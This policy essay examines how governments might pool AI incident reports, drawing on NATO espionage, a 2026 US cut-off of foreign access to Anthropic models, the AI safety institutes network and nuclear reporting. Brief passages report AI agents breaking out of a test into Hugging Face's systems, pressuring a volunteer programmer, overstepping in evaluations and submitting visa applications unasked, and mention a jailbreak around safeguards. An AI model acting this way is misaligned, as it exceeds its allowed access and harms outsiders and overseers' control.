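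Estonia's prosecutor-general said Simm took at least a few hundred classified documents, while the country's security police later gave a figure of at least 3,294 internal Estonian documents, according to The Baltic Times' *Toots warns of increasing espionage*. NATO's assessors called Simm the most damaging spy in the alliance's history, but the head of Estonia's security police said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe". Lobjakas (2009) notes in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* that Simm had full access only from 2004 to 2006 and that the largest allies were already filtering what they gave NATO.

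Estonian police arrested Simm in September 2008, after an investigation involving German and American agencies, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO sent investigators to Tallinn and kept their findings secret. It responded publicly in April 2009 by expelling two Russian diplomats. The Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Expels Two Russian Diplomats* (2009) notes that this happened the same day NATO and Russia formally resumed contacts after the war in Georgia.

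NATO did not announce any changes to its vetting rules or any new limits on Estonia's access. The 2017 merger put the NATO Office of Security under the same chief as the intelligence staff, but the allies said they were responding to Russia's behaviour and terrorism, and some services soon wanted to separate the office again.

### The arithmetic of membership

A simple calculation can illustrate the case for a small pool. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of the *n* members leaks that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises as *n* grows.

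| Members | Expected leaks per year | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Five Eyes) | 0.05 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 32 (NATO) | 0.32 | 27.5% | 96% |
| 193 (United Nations) | 1.93 | 86% | almost 100% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it looks too low for Five Eyes. Its five members have had four well-known leakers in about twenty years, a rate of roughly 4% per member per year. At that rate, a pool of five has an 18% chance of a leak each year, so it would be unwise to plan on no leaks.

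The assumption that every member is equally risky is plainly false, and the differences between members matter a good deal. If five members each have a 1% chance of leaking and a sixth with a 20% chance joins, the total risk rises from 5% to 24%, almost as much as if 27 more members at 1% had joined. Governments in a pool should therefore care more about whom they admit than how many. The risky member may be hard to spot, however. Simm's case fits the suspicion that newcomers are dangerous, but Rupp came from West Germany, which had been in NATO since 1955. He also worked for the alliance itself, which shows that a pool can leak from its own headquarters, however few governments belong.

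Leaks are also not independent of one another. NATO's investigators believed that Simm's Russian handler ran a whole network in the Baltic states, and a flaw in a shared computer system could expose every member at once. If all 32 members always leaked together, the yearly chance of a leak would be only 1%, the same as for a single country, but that leak would be enormous. Hostile services also choose their targets. Russia needed a spy in only one allied capital to read a document that all of them received, so it could concentrate on the easiest.

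Limiting who may read a report reduces the risk of a leak, at least in theory. If only eight of the 32 governments can open a file, the yearly chance that it leaks falls from 27.5% to about 8%. Such limits failed in both NATO cases. Rupp had joined to work on economics but obtained plans for nuclear war, and Simm was the official who applied the limits in Estonia.

The chance of a leak also depends on how long a report must stay secret. A report that must stay secret for one month, until a developer has repaired its model, has about a 3% chance of leaking from a pool of 32 and 15% from a pool of 193. These figures treat a leak as a single event, however, and a spy may stay in place for years. Suppose instead that each member country has a 1% chance per year of a new spy starting work there, and that each spy lasts twelve years, as Rupp did at NATO. The chance that at least one spy is active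 at any given moment is then about 45% in a pool of five and 98% in a pool of 32. On those assumptions, even a small pool should circulate its most dangerous reports as if a spy might read them.

The calculation also leaves out how much harm a leak would do. An 86% chance that incident counts and general lessons leak is nothing to worry about, but a 5% chance that working attack code leaks could be unacceptable. The arithmetic is a good reason to withhold details that would let someone reproduce an incident from most members, but a poor reason to exclude most countries from a pool that holds only summaries and lessons.

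### How states share without much trust

Drawing on earlier research, Ballast writes that intelligence services share when they have a common threat, mutual trust, something useful to gain, good diplomatic relations, or some combination of these. A strong enough threat can partly make up for a lack of trust. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western services worked with unfamiliar partners in Africa, the Middle East and Asia because they judged the information on terrorism worth the risk.

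In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2009), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues that states which distrust each other can still cooperate if the stronger one can supervise the weaker one's intelligence work. Because the stronger state can check what its partner does, it needs less faith in its partner's intentions. The Fusion Centre, which has an American sponsor and commander, is a mild version of this. In an AI pool, the United States might insist on inspecting how a partner stores reports before sending any.

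American officers have long recognized that supervision weakens legitimacy among allies. Gordon describes a classified 1984 article in which Edward Atkeson, a retired US general, proposed putting American intelligence at the service of NATO's commanders. Atkeson warned that allies might see the plan as an American takeover, although he intended the opposite. Governments without a frontier developer could easily feel the same about an AI pool whose main contributor also inspected everyone else.

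The United States gives a lot of intelligence to allies who can return little. Byman (2025) lists closer military, economic and diplomatic ties among the benefits to the United States, along with information about threats. The exchange would be more even for AI incidents. A small country may have no spy satellites, but people use AI models in its hospitals, banks and schools, and some of them will notice faults that nobody at the developer has seen.

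Pressure from the top is less likely to work. Jennifer Sims, an intelligence scholar whom Ballast quotes, predicts that cooperation becomes defensive and "hollow" when political necessity drives it more than the need for information does. If ministers announced an AI incident pool at a summit, their agencies could fill it with material that was already public.

### Whether new members make the old ones hold back

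Sims also expects the least trusted member to set the quality of what a group exchanges. Chris Clough, whom Ballast also quotes, says that guaranteed security falls as the number of partners rises. If they are right, existing allies should have contributed less, or at least blander reports, after each enlargement of NATO.

Some of NATO's history is consistent with uneven trust among its members. Gordon recalls that protecting information remained paramount while NATO was admitting former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, whose intelligence services had been "on the other side". Ballast cites mistrust of new allies and insecure storage as reasons why Five Eyes material did not automatically reach the rest of the alliance. An analyst told Lobjakas that, even before Simm's arrest, older members saw corruption and immature courts in the new ones as risks.

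The large allies were withholding intelligence long before enlargement. Ballast writes that they did so from the outset because they thought the Brussels headquarters was insecure. Rupp spied there for twelve years, so their concern was justified. New members may have given them another reason to withhold intelligence.

Recent testimony suggests that enlargement has not reduced sharing. RBC-Ukraine's *US shares unprecedented amount of intelligence* (2025) reports that a NATO official, speaking in 2025 after Finland and Sweden had joined, saw no sign of a slowdown and said everyone, including the United States, was sharing more. But an official in that position would be unlikely to announce a decline, and the statement covers the amount of intelligence, not how candid it is. Finland and Sweden also joined because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which gave every ally a reason to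 share more, so an increase after they joined can't show that enlargement does no harm.

As NATO grows, allies will most likely keep sending reports to the whole alliance but save the most valuable and sensitive ones for two or three partners. The common pool may then become less useful while still receiving many reports. Outsiders can't check this for NATO because the contributions are secret. Members of an AI incident pool could check it for their own pool by recording what share of reports include technical causes and comparing that share before and after each new member joins.

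## The 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American AI models

In June 2026 the United States barred all foreigners, including citizens of its NATO and Five Eyes allies, from using two of Anthropic's newest models. The order did not cover incident reports, but most frontier developers are American, so the episode gives some idea of how the United States might treat its partners in a pool of incident reports.

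### Eighteen days in June

In April, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in computer code, to a few organisations so they could repair their own systems. By June the users included healthcare, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union was offered access in early June after weeks of negotiation. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards, to the general public.

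At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

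The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other models on the market could do the same. Anthropic complied, but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

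The Commerce Department withdrew the directive in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. On 30 June the department lifted the directive altogether, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) says the order lasted 18 days and argues that it crossed a threshold because Washington had intervened in access to named commercial models that people were already using.

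The cut-off began with something close to an incident report. Someone found a suspected fault in a model and told the US government, which acted within three days of the model's launch. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so its staff were well placed to judge how serious the jailbreak was. There is no public sign that AISI or any allied government saw the evidence before the models became unavailable.

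### How the allies took it

The directive did not exempt Canada, a Five Eyes member, so a security engineer at a Canadian bank had the same status under it as a Chinese intelligence officer. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models, according to CFR's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*.

Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the embargo brands allies as adversaries and pushes them towards other suppliers, which resembles a security dilemma between allies. The cut-off reminded him of the Snowden story, which broke in 2013 while he was acting US commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everybody else and sent foreign customers looking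 for other suppliers. As evidence that the embargo is having a similar effect, Kerry cites about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which some 46 countries are supporting with public money to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the embargo can at most have sped them up.

Restoring access did not settle the matter, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to have a part in the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". His complaint was about input legitimacy, and a government could make it even if it had access to every model it wanted. The Five Eyes ministers who called for timely access to frontier models in Sydney that August probably had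 the events of June in mind as well.

### What the G7 agreed at Évian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still switched off. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports, citing diplomatic sources, that delegates spoke to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at the opening dinner about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", either countries or companies, from the ban. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* adds that these partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The scheme would have been a club for access to models, and the United States would presumably have chosen its members.

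The G7 leaders put much less in writing. In their statement on the economy, they asked their cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks, to "enhance information sharing" in light of recent developments in frontier models, though only "as appropriate". They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models.

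None of these commitments requires anyone to report an AI incident. *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the summit, had offered the leaders a more specific idea. It proposed a shared mechanism for reporting incidents involving AI agents in critical sectors, as the foundation of a joint early warning system. The cyber expert group could perhaps do a little of this work. Its field would cover a case in which a model helped someone break into a bank, but not the British near miss of July, in which an agent pressured a volunteer programmer.

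President Macron expected progress on trusted partners within weeks, but no arrangement between governments seems to have followed. By September, "trusted partners" had become the name of a White House programme that gives companies advanced models before the public gets them, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders were unsure how it worked. Five US senators had written to the administration on 3 August to ask, among other things, what standards it applied when it restricted a model, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

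### The American security case

The case for the June order is that a model able to find flaws in code can also help attack the systems that run it. According to the America First Policy Institute, officials feared that military intelligence users in China or Russia could deploy the models once somebody had shown how to bypass the safeguards. A government with that fear has good reason to act before explaining its decision. If the officials were wrong, customers lost a product for a few weeks, but if they were right, waiting to consult thirty allies might have given an adversary time to break into a power grid.

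This justifies cutting off Chinese and Russian users. Cutting off Canadians needs a further argument, such as that the United States cannot supervise users abroad or that hostile services will get in through the weakest ally. The spies in NATO make the second worry reasonable. But Snowden and Teixeira were Americans, and if foreign employees of approved American firms could use the models from 26 June, access by then depended on employer rather than nationality. Chatham House also doubts that such restrictions can fully prevent these capabilities from spreading.

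The administration gave a better reason in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Software companies do something similar when they repair a flaw before announcing it. In an incident pool, the same approach would give the United States a head start over its allies. But hospitals and banks in allied countries often run the same software, and they would stay exposed without knowing it. A pool could limit the damage by fixing the head start in advance, for instance at three days.

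This dispute was short as well. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations and not to AISI. On 11 October, about two and a half weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Customers can tolerate a delay of two or three weeks in getting a new product, but the same delay may make an incident warning useless.

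### Why the host country would hold most of the reports

The United States could withhold incident reports more easily than models, because no customer would notice a missing report. It is also starting to collect these reports. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies had a national security obligation to disclose such incidents, but it named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

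Companies will send these reports to federal officials, and the administration has not publicly promised to pass any of them to allies. If officials classify a report, originator control will apply, and Britain and Canada will need American permission even to discuss it with each other. For now, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted at the end of November.

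Export law might also limit incident sharing. American rules treat the release of controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export. If the Commerce Department placed a model under export controls again, Anthropic might need a licence to explain to AISI in any depth why the model had failed.

Allies that lose access to a model also lose the chance to discover incidents themselves. Had the directive stayed in force, AISI could not have run Mythos 5 in its July test, and most of what went wrong there would never have happened or come to light. Fewer incidents would be good, but the model would still have had the tendency behind them. Chicago Policy Review also raises the possibility that the United States will sell different versions of the same system to different countries. A fault that testers found in the export version might then be absent from the American one, or the reverse,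 so every report would have to specify the version.

### A pool without the United States

Britain was looking for other partners before the cut-off. On 28 April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States, home to five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). At Évian, Macron announced that several democratic powers would start building a platform for common AI standards, including for cybersecurity, as Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports. Either group of countries could set up an incident pool, though neither plan is one.

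Such a pool would have more to share than the 70% figure suggests, because American companies sell their models in Europe and have duties there. In one of the most serious incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that summer and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU authorities may not have learned much, because EU rules don't require an independent investigation, as GovAI points out.

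The members could add complaints from their own users and findings from their own testing institutes, which could study downloadable Chinese models without permission from the American or Chinese government. They would then have plenty of incident counts and summaries, and would know the technical causes of some failures.

A pool of middle powers would know least about what happens inside American companies before a model is released. Only Anthropic could have found its January incident, and the pool would depend on companies choosing to publish such discoveries, as Anthropic did. It also could not count on a company to defy Washington. Anthropic appears to have gone along with the September request about AISI, even though it was only a request.

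A middle-power pool would also gain little legitimacy among countries outside it. Bitter observes that the G7's arrangements leave out China, and a group of Britain, France, Germany and Canada would leave out the Global South as well.

The middle powers could invite the United States to join their pool of incident reports, but keep the reports on their own servers and rely on their own testers and reporting laws, so that the pool would survive another cut-off like the one in June. They could also trade reports of failures in European and Canadian workplaces, which American developers and officials would want. The EU's reporting duty would be the most valuable part of this arrangement, and the US government may press the EU to weaken it. In July, while an EU delegation was in the United States to plan talks on technology, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the bloc's legislation was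 "not up for negotiation".

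## The international network of AI safety institutes and the question of China's membership

France and Canada, two of the middle powers that Britain named as partners in April 2026, already work with Britain and the United States in an international network of AI safety institutes such as AISI. The network has ten members, not including China. There is no public sign that the network pools incident reports, but its staff are the people most likely to read such reports, and its members have already had to decide whom to admit.

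### How the network got its ten members

The idea for the network came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024, published by the UK government), declaring that they wanted a network "among key partners". China sent representatives to the summit but did not sign.

The United States then decided the initial membership. In September 2024, the American secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member for now, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, take part only through the EU. The network opened in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States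 as members.

Shortly before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible and was more a gathering of institutes than an organisation. Its later announcements don't describe a procedure either. The American invitation had called the ten "initial" members, but AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the same ten in July 2026.

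Having an institute does not seem to determine membership. Australia was a founding member, yet its institute was still being set up in May 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). India announced an institute in January 2025 and is still not on the list, though the network planned to meet at India's AI summit the following year. India may never have asked to join. But a new member would presumably need the existing members' agreement, and the United States would have a strong say, so the network chooses its members much as a restricted pool does.

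Kenya is the network's only member from the Global South, which therefore has very little say. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint test that Kenya took part in, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. English-speaking testers easily miss faults in other languages. But the department does not list Kenya among those who attended the directors' meeting in July 2025.

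### A new name without "safety"

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and a long-term focus on the science of testing. Britain became the network's coordinator.

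The announcement does not mention American politics, but the new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, because it refers to measurement instead of safety. In February 2025 Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

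The change also moved the network further from incident reporting. The Seoul statement had listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps its signatories might take, and Adan and colleagues had suggested a permanent working group on the subject, but the announcement of the new name doesn't mention incidents.

However, testing and incidents are hard to separate. The British near miss of July 2026 was an evaluation that went wrong. That month the network finished its first guide for evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and AISI said that further guidance would focus particularly on agents. AISI's advice to restrict internet access and watch tests live would fit in that further guidance. The first guide is public and also addresses evaluators outside the network, so a tester in Beijing or Lagos could read such advice without belonging to the network.

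### What the members are known to exchange

The members run joint tests and publish the results. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the third joint test, which examined how to test agents for fraud, cyber security problems and leaks of sensitive information. The members have also published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content and, in February 2026, a list of testing practices they agree on. Most of this work is public, so little of it could leak.

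None of these announcements records one member sending another an incident report, and outsiders don't know whether the network has a secure channel for doing so. Staff who meet several times a year may well tell each other about mishaps informally. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego discussions, lists what to share and what to withhold among the questions members had not settled.

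### Thurnherr's three groups

Lara Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, had already proposed an answer in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025). The paper concentrates on the British and American institutes because they have the most information to share. Their countries have frontier developers, and companies talk to the institutes.

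She sees three reasons for them to be generous. If institutes agree on standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to a lenient country. Openness makes the two governments look responsible, which helps when they want cooperation later. Other institutes can also take on part of the work instead of repeating it. Her main worries are that companies will stop confiding in an institute that passes on their information, and that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

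If a piece of information seems useful to share, she applies two tests to it:

1. Does it include material that may be proprietary to a company?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable models or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each question can be no, unclear or yes. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole network. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the information for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally bilaterally. Otherwise, the institute decides case by case, according to its government's priorities.

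| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons from running an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; results of tests on models already released; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods |
| Withhold | Test results and model access before release; reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies; model weights and other trade secrets |

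Incident definitions are in the first group because discussing them would reveal no secrets. Governments would discuss how much damage an event must do to count as an incident, and what it means for an AI system to "cause" one. Thurnherr thinks these discussions could make an international reporting system easier to establish.

The only incident reports she classifies are those on cyber incidents at frontier companies. She would withhold these because a detailed report could expose a company's weaknesses and help someone steal its models, though she allows that less detailed versions might be shareable. She does not classify reports of accidents or ordinary misuse. By her tests, the number of runs in which AISI's agents overstepped would be safe to share, but the analysis of why they did so would need a decision each time.

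The cyber incidents look misplaced. If thieves copy the weights of an American frontier model, a report on how they got in fails both tests and belongs in the last group. But a two-line warning that the model has been stolen, with a note of what it can do, reveals no trade secret and gives the thieves no new information. Although the warning would embarrass the company and might lower its share price, other governments would need to know that day, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

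Thurnherr recognises that benefit when she mentions that such reports could prepare other institutes for the misuse of a stolen model. But her two tests measure only the danger of sharing, so they treat mildly useful and urgent information alike. A third test, of whether the recipients will come to harm if nobody tells them, would help. It would move the short warning to the first group and leave the account of the break-in where it is. She might not object, since she writes that her categories are too general and that later work should divide them.

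Canada's institute would share more than Thurnherr would. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the network, proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. Even results that document jailbreak methods could go securely to government institutions such as the network's members, whereas Thurnherr would have an institute think hard before sending such methods in detail to all nine partners. If the members follow the Canadian advice, each new member will receive working ways around the safeguards of commercial models, and the choice of members will matter far more than it has so far.

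### Whether to admit China's counterpart

China had no national AI safety institute when the network opened, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports several private guesses about why China was not a member: Chinese officials had been slow to create an institute, the organisers wanted like-minded partners, or Beijing feared the embarrassment of creating one and then not being invited. The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation, because Australia joined without one.

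In February 2025, three months after the launch, China presented its counterpart at the Paris summit. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and says its role is to represent China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. Its founding proposals included more information sharing between research institutions, companies and governments.

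The best reason to admit the Chinese association is that China has frontier developers, whose internal failures foreign institutes can't discover by testing downloaded models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that several of the association's member institutions test models, in some cases to see whether the models would help a user make dangerous chemicals.

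The association itself may know much less. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues saw no sign that it tested models or had its own staff or budget, and they could not establish its exact relationship to the government. They did think a clear point of contact for foreigners was useful. Admitting the association would therefore give the network well-connected people to call after an incident, but probably not a supply of incident reports, unless Beijing also told companies to report to the association.

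The other attraction of Chinese membership is shared definitions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's existing reporting rule is largely about illegal content, so Chinese and British officials could agree to report "safety incidents" and then count quite different events. If they worked together regularly, they would discover the misunderstanding early.

Sharing incident reports with China may not require its membership in the network. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report with a co-lead from Cambridge, defines an AI incident in nearly the same terms as the OECD and takes its incident counts from the OECD's monitor. The report also suggests that China's absence is only part of the problem. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and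 sharing near misses, so many countries would still have little to report if the network admitted China.

Opponents of Chinese membership worry first about test methods. A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon also shows how to get that help, and Thurnherr adds that leaked results could point a rival towards research it had not thought promising. One of the association's institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. Another does work for the military industry. Technical cooperation between rivals carries such risks in any forum, but it already happens on a large scale. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Admitting China would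 newly expose only what the network keeps private, and outsiders can't tell how much that is.

Companies might also stop cooperating if China joined, and AISI and CAISI get much of their information about unreleased models from firms that volunteer it. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing such material even among the network's present members, partly because some have weaker cyber security than the British and American institutes. If the institutes follow that advice, China could join without the institutes losing the companies' trust. The objection is a strong reason not to send China test results, but only a weak reason not to discuss definitions with it.

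The hardest obstacle to Chinese membership is keeping American support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), an announcement by the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. Admitting a Chinese delegation would be awkward given that aim. If the United States left in protest, the network would lose the government closest to most frontier developers and gain an association with no clear authority over Chinese ones, which would leave it worse placed to collect incident reports. Other members have been less wary of China. AISI has approached Chinese organisations in the past, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on testing models for weaknesses.

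Adan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which China becomes a non-voting associate, or particular Chinese institutions join single projects as observers. Britain did something similar at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where Chinese officials attended only some meetings. A short project on incident definitions would be a sensible place to start, since it passes both of Thurnherr's tests and would end on a fixed date if it went badly.

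China may no longer be very interested in joining the network. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Now that China has an organisation of its own, an observer's seat in a network that the Americans founded is worth less to it than before.

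## Nuclear incident reporting through the IAEA

Early on 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government told nobody abroad for two days. Staff at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away, were the first outsiders to notice, when instruments detected radioactive particles on workers. They looked for a leak in their own plant before realising that the particles had come in with the air. Moscow announced the accident on the evening of 28 April.

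Only Soviet officials knew what had happened, so a pool of Western allies could not have warned Sweden earlier. Governments therefore turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations. Both superpowers already belonged, China had joined in 1984, and almost every country is a member today.

### What a state must report, and to whom

IAEA members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session from 24 to 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Any state could sign it, and it would enter into force once three states had consented to be bound by it.

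The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries that may be physically affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send whatever details it has that would help those countries protect their people, such as the cause, the size and height of the release, the weather and its own measurements. The IAEA passes the first warning to all its members and gives the details to any member that asks. Recipients may use the details freely unless the state has supplied them in confidence.

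The treaty does not cover cases where a plant narrowly avoids a release, and it sets no penalty for failing to report. A party may also opt out of both arbitration and the International Court of Justice, the two means of settling disputes that negotiation does not resolve.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not mention nuclear weapons. Its list of facilities and activities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores and transport. States "may" give notice of accidents outside the list but are not required to. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States announced that they would voluntarily report weapons accidents too. A treaty on AI incidents would probably also leave reporting on military systems voluntary, and many of the most dangerous failures could then go unreported.

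The duty to warn affected countries is harder to transfer to AI. After a nuclear accident, officials can use wind forecasts to predict which countries are in danger. A company that finds a fault in a model it runs on its own servers can look up where its customers are. But nobody has a complete list of the people who have downloaded an open model, so the only safe course would be to warn every country.

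### Who may read about a faulty reactor

A different system, which predates the Chernobyl accident, covers the near misses that the treaty leaves out. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a branch of the OECD, began a trial exchange of reports on power plant incidents in 1980. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* set out its rules a few years later. If a backup generator fails at a plant in Finland, for example, the Finnish authority sends the NEA a short description within a month and normally a detailed report within three months. The detailed report names the plant, the manufacturer and the affected parts, and gives the possible causes and the lessons. The NEA forwards each report to the other countries within three working days. If one of them asks a question, all of them receive the answer.

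These reports are "restricted" by default, meaning each national authority decides who in its country may read them for official purposes. Finland could instead ask for its report on a broken generator to be "confidential". Only the people and organisations on an agreed list would then receive it, and they would need Finland's permission to pass it on. Five Eyes and NATO use the same rule, which is called originator control.

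The IAEA now runs the system jointly with the NEA under the name International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). According to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, 37 countries took part in 2022, and each appoints authorised users to submit reports and distribute the ones it receives. The United States, China and Russia all belong. The IAEA's newer *IRS Guidelines* (2022) may have changed details such as the deadlines, but the reports are still not public.

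The public gets a digest of the reports. The digest for 2015 to 2017 (NEA, 2020) draws its lessons from 246 reports, or about 82 a year. The world had roughly 440 working reactors at the time, so countries sent in fewer than one report a year for every five reactors. Either serious faults are rare or national authorities are selective about what they report, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

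Governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to give the public a quick account of a single event. It runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, the rating for Chernobyl. Anyone can read the ratings, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Reports* page directs readers to an IAEA website for them. The page also has the regulator's own event notifications going back to 1999, so some countries publish much that others might keep within the IRS. But governments rate their own events. An AI version would also be harder to apply consistently, because harm from a model has no equivalent of a radiation dose.

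Power companies exchange event reports separately, through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Teams of staff from other companies also inspect each member's plants. WANO keeps the reports and the inspection findings from the public.

| System | Who reports | Who reads | What they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 convention | The state where the accident happened | Affected states and all IAEA members | An urgent warning, with details on request |
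| IRS | National authorities | Authorised users in participating countries | Causes, repairs and lessons, including near misses |
| INES | National authorities | Anyone | A severity rating and a short description |
| WANO | Plant operators | Other operators | Event reports and lessons |

Operators have good reasons to report to one another. Many run reactors of the same design, so a fault in one plant may also exist in another. An accident in one country can also turn voters in other countries against nuclear power. In Italy, a referendum the year after Chernobyl led the country to close its plants. Most operators also lose little by being frank, because a Japanese power company does not compete with a French one for customers.

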